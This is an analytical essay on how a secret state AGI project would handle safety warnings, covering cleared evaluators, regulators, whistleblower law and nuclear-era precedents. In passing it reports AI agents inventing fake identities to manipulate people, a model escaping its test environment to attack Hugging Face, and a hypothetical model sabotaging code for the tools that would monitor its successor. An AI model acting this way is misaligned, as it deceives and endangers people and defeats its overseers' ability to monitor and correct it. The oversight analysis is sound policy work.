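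Government testing doesn't have to be secret. The British government's AI Security Institute published an incident report in 2026 after AI agents misbehaved during its own security tests by creating fake identities and using them to manipulate people. The report somewhat embarrassed the institute, but it gave other testers a warning.

### What cleared outsiders could still do

A state project could give outside evaluators security clearances and let them examine its models. This would preserve some kinds of scrutiny better than others.

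| What outsiders can do now | What might happen in a classified project |
|---|---|
| Examine internal evidence, as METR does at Anthropic | Cleared evaluators could continue, perhaps with better access, but officials would choose them |
| Publish a verdict | They would need the government's permission |
| Publish the evidence behind it | They could probably publish very little |
| Reveal that important evidence is missing | They might not be allowed to say even this |
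| Test released models | Anyone could, if the project released any |
| Learn from another developer's safety work | Separate state laboratories could exchange secrets under orders; a single merged project would have nobody to learn from |

Evaluators with security clearances would help most with finding and judging warning signs, because neither requires publishing anything. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, several dozen vetted outsiders are enough to uncover what Agent-4 is hiding. Cleared evaluators could also see material that a company would keep from METR for commercial reasons, since a project without competitors has no trade secrets to protect.

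Evaluators of a secret project would find it harder to make its leaders act. METR's criticism puts pressure on Anthropic because customers, journalists and members of Congress can read it. A secret report with the same findings would go to the project's leaders, who could ignore it. The public also could not tell whether the government had picked competent evaluators or ones who tended to agree with it.

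A project would need to hide more about some subjects than others. Anthropic let METR publish its review of the misalignment argument without deletions, but removed most of the key evidence about how fast Anthropic's research was going. If a state project followed the same pattern, it could release a good deal about deception and sabotage while keeping its research methods secret. But security officials may classify the safety evidence along with everything else, because they can get into trouble for releasing too much but rarely for releasing too little.

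### Who would investigate a state project

Regulators can demand safety information from private developers. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A company can choose what to show METR, but it can end up in court if it refuses a subpoena.

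The FTC is an imperfect substitute for a safety regulator. Its investigations must concern whether a company misled or harmed its customers, so they might not cover a model that deceived only its own developers. An administration already fighting Anthropic in court could also use an investigation to pressure the company. Even so, the FTC can obtain internal records of an incident that a company would prefer not to disclose.

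The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not easily demand documents from a state project, because it polices businesses, not other parts of the government. If the project were a joint venture with private shareholders, the FTC might still have some formal authority. But the project could reply that the documents were classified. The president, who appoints the commission's members, would also want the project to succeed.

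An inspector general would be the nearest replacement. Inspectors general work inside federal departments, audit programmes, investigate misconduct, and report to both Congress and the head of the department. They can hold clearances and demand internal records, so one with a few good alignment researchers on staff might learn more about a model than the FTC could. But they are easier to remove than judges or legislators, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

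Congress is harder for a president to control, and it can withhold a project's money. It already relies on outsiders for technical help. On 30 September METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and METR published the full testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Senators from both parties could question him in public because nothing he had to tell them was classified. If the same incident happened inside a secret state project, a committee would have to hear about it in a closed session. Its members would probably have fewer experts to consult, and they could not tell voters what they had heard.

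## Whether staff of a state project could raise the alarm

Congress can question a secret project about a warning sign only if someone tells it about the sign, and if the project excludes outsiders, that person has to be a member of staff. Suppose a researcher finds the pattern from the invented example, in which the newest model writes excellent code except when it works on the tools that will monitor its successor. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the model is doing this on purpose. Her manager blames a shortage of good training data, and the launch is in two weeks. Whom she can safely tell depends on who employs her and whether the work is secret.

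### At a company in California

In a private company, she would probably start by asking someone on another team to check her figures. She could also get an outside opinion through Third Opinion, a service that lets AI company staff put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

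An employee who wanted to make a formal report could use SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers set up an anonymous internal channel for certain staff. The company has to update her every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any she has accused. She could also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars developers from punishing her for these reports or preventing them by contract. If she lost her job and showed that her report had contributed, the company would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge could also grant her temporary protection while the case continued.

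An employee who notices an odd pattern of coding errors might not qualify for these rights. They cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, who must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. It would be hard to link the coding errors to harm on that scale.

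She has a better chance if she can point to a broken law. SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. She suspects something very close to this. The company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, and California protects any employee who reports her employer because she reasonably believes it has broken the law. But the company could reply that it found errors, not deception, and so had nothing to report.

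The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even if the danger is imminent. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can sue for more. Contractors have no protection, even though companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken.

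### Shares, contracts and the missing federal law

An employee might worry more about her contract than about the law. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

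Outsiders find it hard to tell why someone was dismissed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff know this.

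Pay adds to the pressure to stay quiet. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing that Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. Staff receive their shares over several years, so someone who loses her job could lose shares she hasn't yet received as well as her salary. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the company could also lose the right to stay in the country.

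Federal law offers little help, because technology workers have no whistleblower statute of their own, as the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would give AI workers one. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, who could report a danger to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a superior at work. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, and no contract could waive these rights.

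Congress has been slow to act on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate version was still in committee in June 2026 with six cosponsors, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, even though 22 groups had backed it in a letter cited in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Also in June, its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass these proposals. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also protects whistleblowers. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could override state laws on leading developers, so staff might gain federal rights but lose some state ones.

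Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to one phrase in it. The bill protects reports that a company has broken a federal law or left its technology open to theft, but it protects other reports only if they concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. A researcher making such a report would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, such as a few hours of extra training for the model. The bill would also leave out many independent evaluators, because they don't work for the developer whose model they test.

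### If the government takes over and classifies the work

Now suppose the same researcher finds the same pattern after her company has become part of a secret state project. She can't consult an outside expert, and need-to-know rules may stop her from asking another team on the project. SB 53 would help her little, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". The federal bill would protect only lawful disclosures, and it is usually a crime to give classified information to someone without clearance.

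A staff member who was an ordinary civil servant would have the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most civilian staff of the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). To be protected, she would have to reasonably believe that she was revealing illegal conduct, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of power, or a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals, the Merit Systems Protection Board can order an agency to reverse them, and she could appeal to a federal court.

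On unclassified work, the act protects staff better than California's law does, because they would not have to belong to a safety team or predict 50 casualties. *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) lists Congress, inspectors general, managers and even the media among the usual audiences for such reports. But the act does not protect staff who give classified information to the media. It also excludes those whose agencies have put them in Schedule Policy/Career, a category for jobs that influence policy. An agency might argue that a senior researcher who advises on whether to release a model has such a job.

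She might instead remain a company employee working under a government contract, which is more likely under soft nationalization. A 2013 defense law protects contractors' staff who report a substantial and specific danger, but not those who work for intelligence agencies. Edward Snowden was an intelligence contractor when he gave secret National Security Agency documents to the media in 2013, and he said that official channels offered contractors no protection. Congress first gave intelligence contractors specific protection from reprisals in 2018. A Senate bill called the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act was on the House's schedule for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

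If an intelligence agency employed her directly, the 1989 act would not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (2024) sets out the usual route to Congress. She would take an "urgent concern" to her agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to pass a credible complaint to the head of the agency. The head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The process could take three weeks, but her model launches in two. If the inspector general rejected her complaint, she could go to the committees herself, but she would first have to notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

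In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence did not forward a complaint about President Trump to Congress, because White House lawyers said that executive privilege protected much of it. The Justice Department advised that the complaint wasn't an "urgent concern", partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and this eventually led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress has since given inspectors general the sole power to decide which complaints are urgent concerns. But if the researcher complained that the president had ignored a warning sign, the president's lawyers could still claim executive privilege.

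### Losing a clearance, or going to the press

A manager in a classified project could get rid of the researcher without dismissing her, because she couldn't do her job if the project suspended her security clearance. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds says that a whistleblower can challenge a suspension only if it lasts at least a year. The project could also investigate her for years or refer her to prosecutors on a pretext, and most whistleblower laws would not prevent either.

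Intelligence staff have weak remedies if they lose a clearance or a job in retaliation for a disclosure. An inspector general can find that an agency retaliated, but the head of the agency may reject the recommendation. The employee can then ask inspectors general from three other agencies to review the case. According to *What Are My IC Protections?*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, she has no right to this review, and it can take 270 days. The agency can reject the reviewers' recommendation too. The 2014 law against retaliatory clearance decisions doesn't let her sue. The agency also only has to show that it would probably have made the same decision without her disclosure, a lower standard than a Californian company has to meet.

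A researcher who lost her job and clearance for raising the alarm would have to find other work. At present, a researcher who falls out with one laboratory can join a competitor or a nonprofit such as METR. If a single project controlled most of the advanced chips, it would be the only place to work on leading models. Consolidation causes this problem, so a private merger could also leave her with nowhere to go. But having several state laboratories might not help much, because losing her clearance would probably shut her out of all of them.

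If every official route failed, a staff member might consider going to the press. A company employee who does this risks her job, her shares and a lawsuit, but someone who leaks defense secrets risks up to ten years in prison per count under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a former intelligence contractor, to five years and three months for giving a news outlet one classified report. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads to the Oversight Committee, but it might never have reached a newspaper if its source had expected a similar sentence.

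### Why "substantial and specific danger" fits misalignment badly

Under several of these laws, the danger must be substantial and specific. A cracked pipe in a nuclear plant fits that description, because engineers can say what might fail and who would be hurt. The researcher, however, doesn't know what her model is trying to do, when it might act or what harm it could cause. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, so a project could easily find someone who thought the alarm was baseless.

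The project could also treat the dispute as a difference of opinion. The Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers, says the 1989 act protects disagreement with a policy only if the employee reasonably believes the policy will lead to a specific danger or another wrong listed in the act. The rules for intelligence staff also exclude differences over "policy, strategy, analysis", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief*. Whether a pattern of errors amounts to sabotage is arguably a question of analysis.

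Sayidali and colleagues view the legal test more favorably. They argue that federal law has used it for decades and that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. They also prefer it to California's threshold of more than 50 casualties. The federal test would probably work well enough for someone who had seen a model break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did before it attacked Hugging Face. It works less well for earlier and weaker signs, when there is still time to investigate.

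Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broadening the test to cover a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Current laws already accept a reasonable belief, but the employee must believe there is a substantial and specific danger. The researcher puts the chance of sabotage at only one in five, so she may not believe that, but she can still reasonably believe that reporting the errors would make a catastrophe less likely.

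A broader test would protect more false alarms. If everyone reported signs like hers, and their estimates were accurate, four reports in five would have innocent causes. The project would need enough competent people to check them all. That seems a modest amount of work when the fifth report could reveal a model that was sabotaging its own monitoring. A less serious project might decide that it didn't have the staff for so much checking, or might protect the reports without reading them carefully.

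### Channels for dissent

Whistleblower laws mostly cover what happens after someone has fallen out with an employer. Some agencies also have dissent channels that let staff disagree officially while staying in their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a state AGI project to have one open to contractors as well as government employees.

Some of these channels only make sure that leaders know about a disagreement. The State Department's channel works roughly this way. A diplomat can use it to object to a policy or propose another, but the department doesn't have to settle the argument. If an AGI project copied it, the researcher's report could reach the director, who might still launch the model on schedule.

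The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, goes further for technical disputes. An employee who thinks a plant is unsafe can submit a "differing professional opinion", which a three-person panel must review. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal the outcome. The Department of Energy, which Harris and Harris expect to oversee any national AI project, has a similar process for technical safety concerns.

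A panel like this would suit the researcher well because it could demand error rates from every team and decide whether her manager's explanation fits them. She might struggle to stay anonymous, though, because few people would have seen the figures. In a project that releases new models every few months, the panel would also have to report quickly or have the power to delay the launch.

Even good procedures don't remove the fear of reprisals. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that this fear has often kept staff from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. The Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower law covers someone who uses such a channel. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress write dissent channels into law.

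### Does state control silence dissent?

For the researcher, secrecy matters more than who owns the project.

| | Company employee in California | Civil servant, unclassified work | Intelligence employee, secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders she may tell | The state's attorney general or a federal authority | Congress, inspectors general, the Special Counsel or the press | Inspectors general and the intelligence committees |
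| Who can reverse a reprisal | A court | The Merit Systems Protection Board or a federal court | Usually only the head of the agency |
| What she risks by going to the press | Her job, her shares and a lawsuit | Retaliation, which the law forbids | Prison |

On paper, the civil servant has the strongest position of the three, and she has no shares to lose. Since 2012, any secrecy agreement she signs has had to include a statement of her rights. OpenAI, by contrast, asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. A government takeover could therefore make dissent easier if most of the company's safety work stayed unclassified.

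Legal rights have not always made civil servants willing to speak, however. Congress first gave federal whistleblowers job protections in 1978, but surveys in 1980 and 1983 still found that about 70 per cent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. Among those who stayed silent, the share who cited fear of reprisal rose from 20 to 37 per cent. Congress passed a stronger act in 1989, partly in response, so the figures may be lower now. They still suggest that staff judge a law by what happens to the first people who rely on it.

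A secret project would probably silence more people than a company does. It could end a career by withdrawing a clearance, and staff would know that a leak could put them in prison. They would still have one advantage over company employees, because the intelligence committees have real power over a project, while California's attorney general may be unable to act at all. But they would need to reach the committees in time and persuade them.

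The joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted could be the worst arrangement for dissent. Its staff might still own shares in the companies that formed it and depend on the government for their clearances, so a researcher who spoke up could lose both their shares and their clearance.

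## How past secret state programmes handled their own dangers

No country has yet run a secret AGI project, so the closest evidence of how one would treat its own warnings comes from older state programmes, most of them nuclear. The important facts in each case are how much pressure there was to hurry, how secret the work was, whether anyone independent could stop it, and what happened.

### The fear that a bomb would ignite the air

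In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each reaction set off more, the whole atmosphere could burn. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, went to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe found that Teller's calculation relied on unjustified assumptions. Bethe later recalled that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

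Teller and two colleagues redid the calculation with very high estimates of the bomb's temperature and still found no danger. Their report, which they circulated at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, although the main calculations came earlier. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The government kept the report classified until 1973.

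So a secret wartime military project found a possible catastrophe, told its leaders and had a competent sceptic examine it. But doing this hardly disrupted the project. A few physicists could settle the question on paper while everyone else carried on, so nobody had to choose between acting on the warning and keeping to the schedule. The physicists also had a personal stake in the answer, because they would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong.

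In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react, but it did, and the bomb released the energy of 15 million tons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The scientists were highly competent, but they shared this assumption, and very few outsiders were allowed to see the design.

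### What Congress and the president heard

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason, but the work continued at full speed even though the project now had an enormous lead.

The Manhattan Project's security was better at keeping out elected officials who might have questioned the project than at keeping out the Soviet Union. Congress paid most of the project's $2 billion cost, but most members didn't know what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the question. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium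 bomb.

In May 1945, a month after Truman became president, Stimson convened the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, it consisted almost entirely of civilians. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised it as a Scientific Panel but had no vote. Stimson created the panel partly to appease scientists who were unhappy about military use of the bomb. Some committee members, such as Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had scientific training, but they had helped run the project from the start.

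The committee met on 31 May and 1 June and recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory began organising their objections only after Compton told them about the committee on 2 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, argued against a surprise attack on Japan and called for international control of atomic energy, warning that an arms race would otherwise follow.

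James Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. According to the Nuclear Museum, Compton attached a note criticising the report's argument, and historians don't know whether Stimson ever read the report. On 16 June 1945, the Scientific Panel wrote in its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

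A month later, Leo Szilard, who had also worked on the Franck Report, petitioned Truman with about 70 colleagues. The petition went through Army channels and did not reach him before the bombing. The public broadcaster WGBH says Truman never learned of the scientists' reservations.

The Franck Report objected to a policy rather than reporting a technical fault, and people still disagree about whether the scientists were right. But its handling shows how a report can fail to reach the person with the power to act. Everyone who handled it on its way up worked for officials who had already made their recommendation. The scientists had no formal dissent channel like those some agencies have today, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to Congress or the public.

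### One agency with two sets of rules

After the war, Congress transferred the bomb factories from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1946 law required the AEC both to produce nuclear weapons and to regulate the safety of their production. Weapons programmes took 70 per cent of its spending for the first 15 years, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history the Library of Congress produced for that board. The government owned the factories, but companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran them under contract.

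The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had expert advisers but was free to ignore them. In 1948 a panel warned that its way of disposing of radioactive waste, "if continued for decades, presents the gravest of problems", but the AEC did continue it for decades. In the late 1950s its reactor safety committee said that a containment building, which traps radioactive material if a reactor fails, was essential for a new reactor at Hanford, in Washington State. The AEC built the reactor without one. In 1966 another report called for major safety reforms, and officials kept it from the public for 21 years.

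From 1954 the AEC also regulated private nuclear power stations. This allows an unusually fair comparison, because one agency oversaw similar technology in the same years, but the public could watch the private stations and hardly see the AEC's own weapons plants. The weapons plants needed no licence. Private stations did, and the licensing process let the public demand hearings and opponents go to court. The AEC therefore needed written standards for private stations that it could defend, and more staff to enforce them.

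Offenhauer says safety rules were loose at first for both commercial nuclear power stations and weapons plants. The commercial rules became much stricter in the 1960s, while contractors at the weapons plants continued to treat safety orders as "goals" they could meet over time. The Atomic Energy Commission could in theory have cancelled their contracts, but it depended on them for its weapons. Secrecy may not explain the whole difference, because the weapons plants were older and did dangerous chemical work that power stations did not.

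In 1974 Congress decided that one agency should not both promote and police nuclear power. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate private power stations. But it left the weapons plants out of the reform. The agency that took them over regulated itself, as did the Department of Energy, which replaced that agency in 1977.

### What the weapons plants did with their freedom

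The public learned in 1983 that a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. At Fernald, Ohio, more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into a river valley over three decades. At another Ohio site, workers had mixed about 50,000 gallons of contaminated oil into the soil. The Department of Energy argued that hazardous waste laws did not apply to its nuclear plants, until a federal judge ruled against it in 1984.

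Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. The Department of Energy began reducing the power only in late 1986, under pressure from the National Academy of Sciences and a Senate committee. An internal report in 1985 had found that staff saw the department's safety offices as "having no clout".

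The arms race made this worse. In the early 1980s the government wanted many more warheads, and the plants put off maintenance and upgrades to make them. An official review in 1981 found that the department was behind the commercial industry in setting standards for reactor operators.

Defenders of the US Department of Energy told Congress in 1987 that critics were confusing old pollution with present danger. They cited low rates of accidents, injuries and lost working days, and falling radiation doses among workers. This defence had some basis, since no American weapons reactor had suffered a disaster like Chernobyl. But a low injury rate is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe, because the Savannah River reactors could have had very few injuries for years and still melted down.

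### A board that can advise but not command

The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 finally persuaded Congress that someone outside the Department of Energy should examine the weapons plants. Legislators disagreed mainly about how much power to give the outside overseer. Representative Norman Dicks proposed an administrator who could suspend operations at an unsafe plant. Senator John Glenn's bill, which became the basis of the law, created a board without that power.

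Opponents of a stronger board feared that it could stop the country from making weapons. Savannah River was the only American source of tritium, a material in nuclear weapons that decays by about 5 per cent a year. They said that closing its reactors for long enough would amount to "unilaterally disarming". They also worried that the board would demand expensive repairs to address minor risks. The final law required the board to consider the cost and feasibility of its recommendations.

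Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. Its five members are experts in nuclear safety who can inspect plants, demand documents and make formal public recommendations. The energy secretary may reject a recommendation but must answer it within a fixed time, and Congress hears about any disagreement. If the danger is severe or imminent, the president hears about it too.

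Energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first two decades, according to Offenhauer. This suggests that advisers can have real influence if officials must answer them in public. But the board had an easier start than an AGI project's advisers would have, and it has never had to ask a government to stop work that the government believed it needed to win a race. The main production plants had already shut down for safety reasons before the board began work, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards.

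A government can also weaken a safety board by leaving seats empty. The board dropped to two members in January 2025 and to one in October (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had warned that with only one member the board might be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without at least three members, the board would be limited to nonbinding advice. The energy secretary does not have to answer such advice the way he must answer a formal recommendation.

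In April 2026, the letterhead of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still listed only one member, Patricia Lee. That month she wrote to the energy secretary about a recent government shutdown, during which contractors had continued nuclear work while most of the federal staff responsible for the weapons plants were on leave. She said in the letter, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026), that the board had kept up its own oversight throughout. In a January letter to Congress, the board complained of delays in getting information from the energy department, though the secretary had not formally refused any request (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

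The vacancies may be due more to neglect than to hostility. Thomas Summers, who left as acting chairman in October 2025, said the administration had "strongly supported" the board's mission and backed a budget increase of about 7 per cent, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 39*. But a larger budget does not fill the vacancies. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board for an AGI project would have the binding powers that Congress denied this board, but it could not use them without members.

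### Three Soviet accidents

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste lost its cooling and exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium works in the Urals. The explosion contaminated several hundred square miles and forced 11,000 people to leave their homes. The plant had been producing plutonium as fast as it could to catch up with the United States, and no outside body could halt production. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

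The CIA learned of an accident at Mayak within a few years but did not tell the American public. Hanford stored millions of gallons of radioactive waste in its own tanks. At the 1987 hearings, an aide to Glenn cited Mayak when he warned that gas could build up in the Hanford tanks and cause an explosion. Americans could have had that discussion 25 years earlier if either government had been more open.

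In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started production without replacing it. The programme violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, so it was even more secret than the nuclear plants. It was also racing against the United States, which had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, though Soviet officials did not believe it had.

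The authorities blamed infected meat and confiscated hospital records. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, an able and independent Harvard biologist, heard the official account from Soviet doctors and found it plausible, because he had to rely on what the government chose to show him. He could not investigate in the city until 1992. His team then disproved the account by showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

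Chernobyl was a civilian power station, but the secretive Soviet nuclear establishment designed its reactors. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reactor's power when operators inserted the rods to shut it down. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 showed that the design could be unstable, and engineers observed the control rod effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers discussed changes but did not make them in time, and nobody properly explained the danger to the operators at Chernobyl. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

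Two of the four steps of safety diligence had worked in this case. Engineers had found the fault and reported it to people who understood it. But the designers were judging their own reactor, the state needed electricity, and the Soviet nuclear inspectorate was too weak to force them to act. Secrecy also took away the operators' last chance to avoid the fault.

### A secret success and two failures in the open

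The US Navy developed its nuclear reactors in a secret programme during an arms race. According to the Navy, its ships have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for three decades, insisted on rigorous testing, thorough training and strict written standards. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to copy his methods.

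Rickover's office both developed the reactors and judged their safety, the same arrangement that had failed at the AEC. But his inspectors did not answer to the ship captains or shipyard managers whose schedules they might disrupt, and they could keep a ship from sailing. The crews also lived a few metres from the reactors, so the Navy had a stronger reason to be careful than the operators of a plant whose waste could drift down a river. And American naval reactors are well understood and change slowly, unlike AI models, which their developers replace every few months.

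NASA, by contrast, is a civilian agency that works largely in public, yet it made a well-known bad decision when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in such cold weather because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen and leak. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but the engineers could not prove that the cold was responsible. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven astronauts died in the launch.

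The engineers had a warning sign but no proof, and managers in effect asked them to prove that launching the shuttle Challenger was unsafe. A presidential commission found that the most senior officials who approved the launch had never heard about the engineers' objection. NASA had plenty of safety staff, but some of them reported to the managers they were supposed to check. Seventeen years later, NASA managers again played down engineers' worries, this time about damage to the shuttle Columbia, and another seven astronauts died.

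Private companies have also ignored warnings. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and its operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. About half of the reactor core melted. Nearly the same sequence had begun at an Ohio power station 18 months earlier, but its operators noticed in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had then urged it to send out new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. As at Chernobyl, people who knew about a danger had not told the operators.

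The NRC could have shut down Three Mile Island, but it also missed the significance of the incident in Ohio. Its rules did limit the damage, because they required commercial reactors to have containment buildings, and the one at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The AEC had rejected its own advisers' recommendation for the weapons reactor at Hanford, which had no containment building.

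### What the cases have in common

| Case | Pressure to hurry | Secrecy | Could anyone independent stop it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Very high, even after Germany was out of the race | Very high | No | Physicists resolved the fear about the atmosphere; objections to using the bomb did not reach Truman |
| US weapons plants, 1946–88 | High, especially in the 1950s and early 1980s | High | No, though courts enforced some environmental laws from 1984 | Widespread contamination and reactors running at unsafe power |
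| Mayak, 1957 | Very high | Very high | No | A tank exploded; the state hid it for 32 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | High, against a rival that had stopped | Very high | No | At least 66 deaths and a false explanation |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Demand for electricity | High about the reactor's faults | Not in practice | The reactor exploded |
| US naval reactors, from the 1950s | High | High | Inspectors from outside the ship's command could | No reactor accident, according to the Navy |
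| Challenger, 1986 | A crowded launch schedule | Low | No | Seven deaths |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Commercial | Low | Yes, the NRC | Half the core melted, but little radiation escaped |

Ownership explains little about how well nuclear programmes handled their dangers. Governments owned both the US Navy's reactors and Chernobyl's, while a private company owned Three Mile Island. Private contractors also did most of the work at the American weapons plants.

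Secrecy made mistakes much slower to correct, though it doesn't always lead to accidents and openness doesn't always prevent them. Presidential commissions reported on Three Mile Island within seven months and on Challenger within five. The weapons plants didn't get an outside safety board until 40 years after the panel first warned about their waste. An AGI project might run for only a few years, so it could easily finish before anyone corrected its mistakes.

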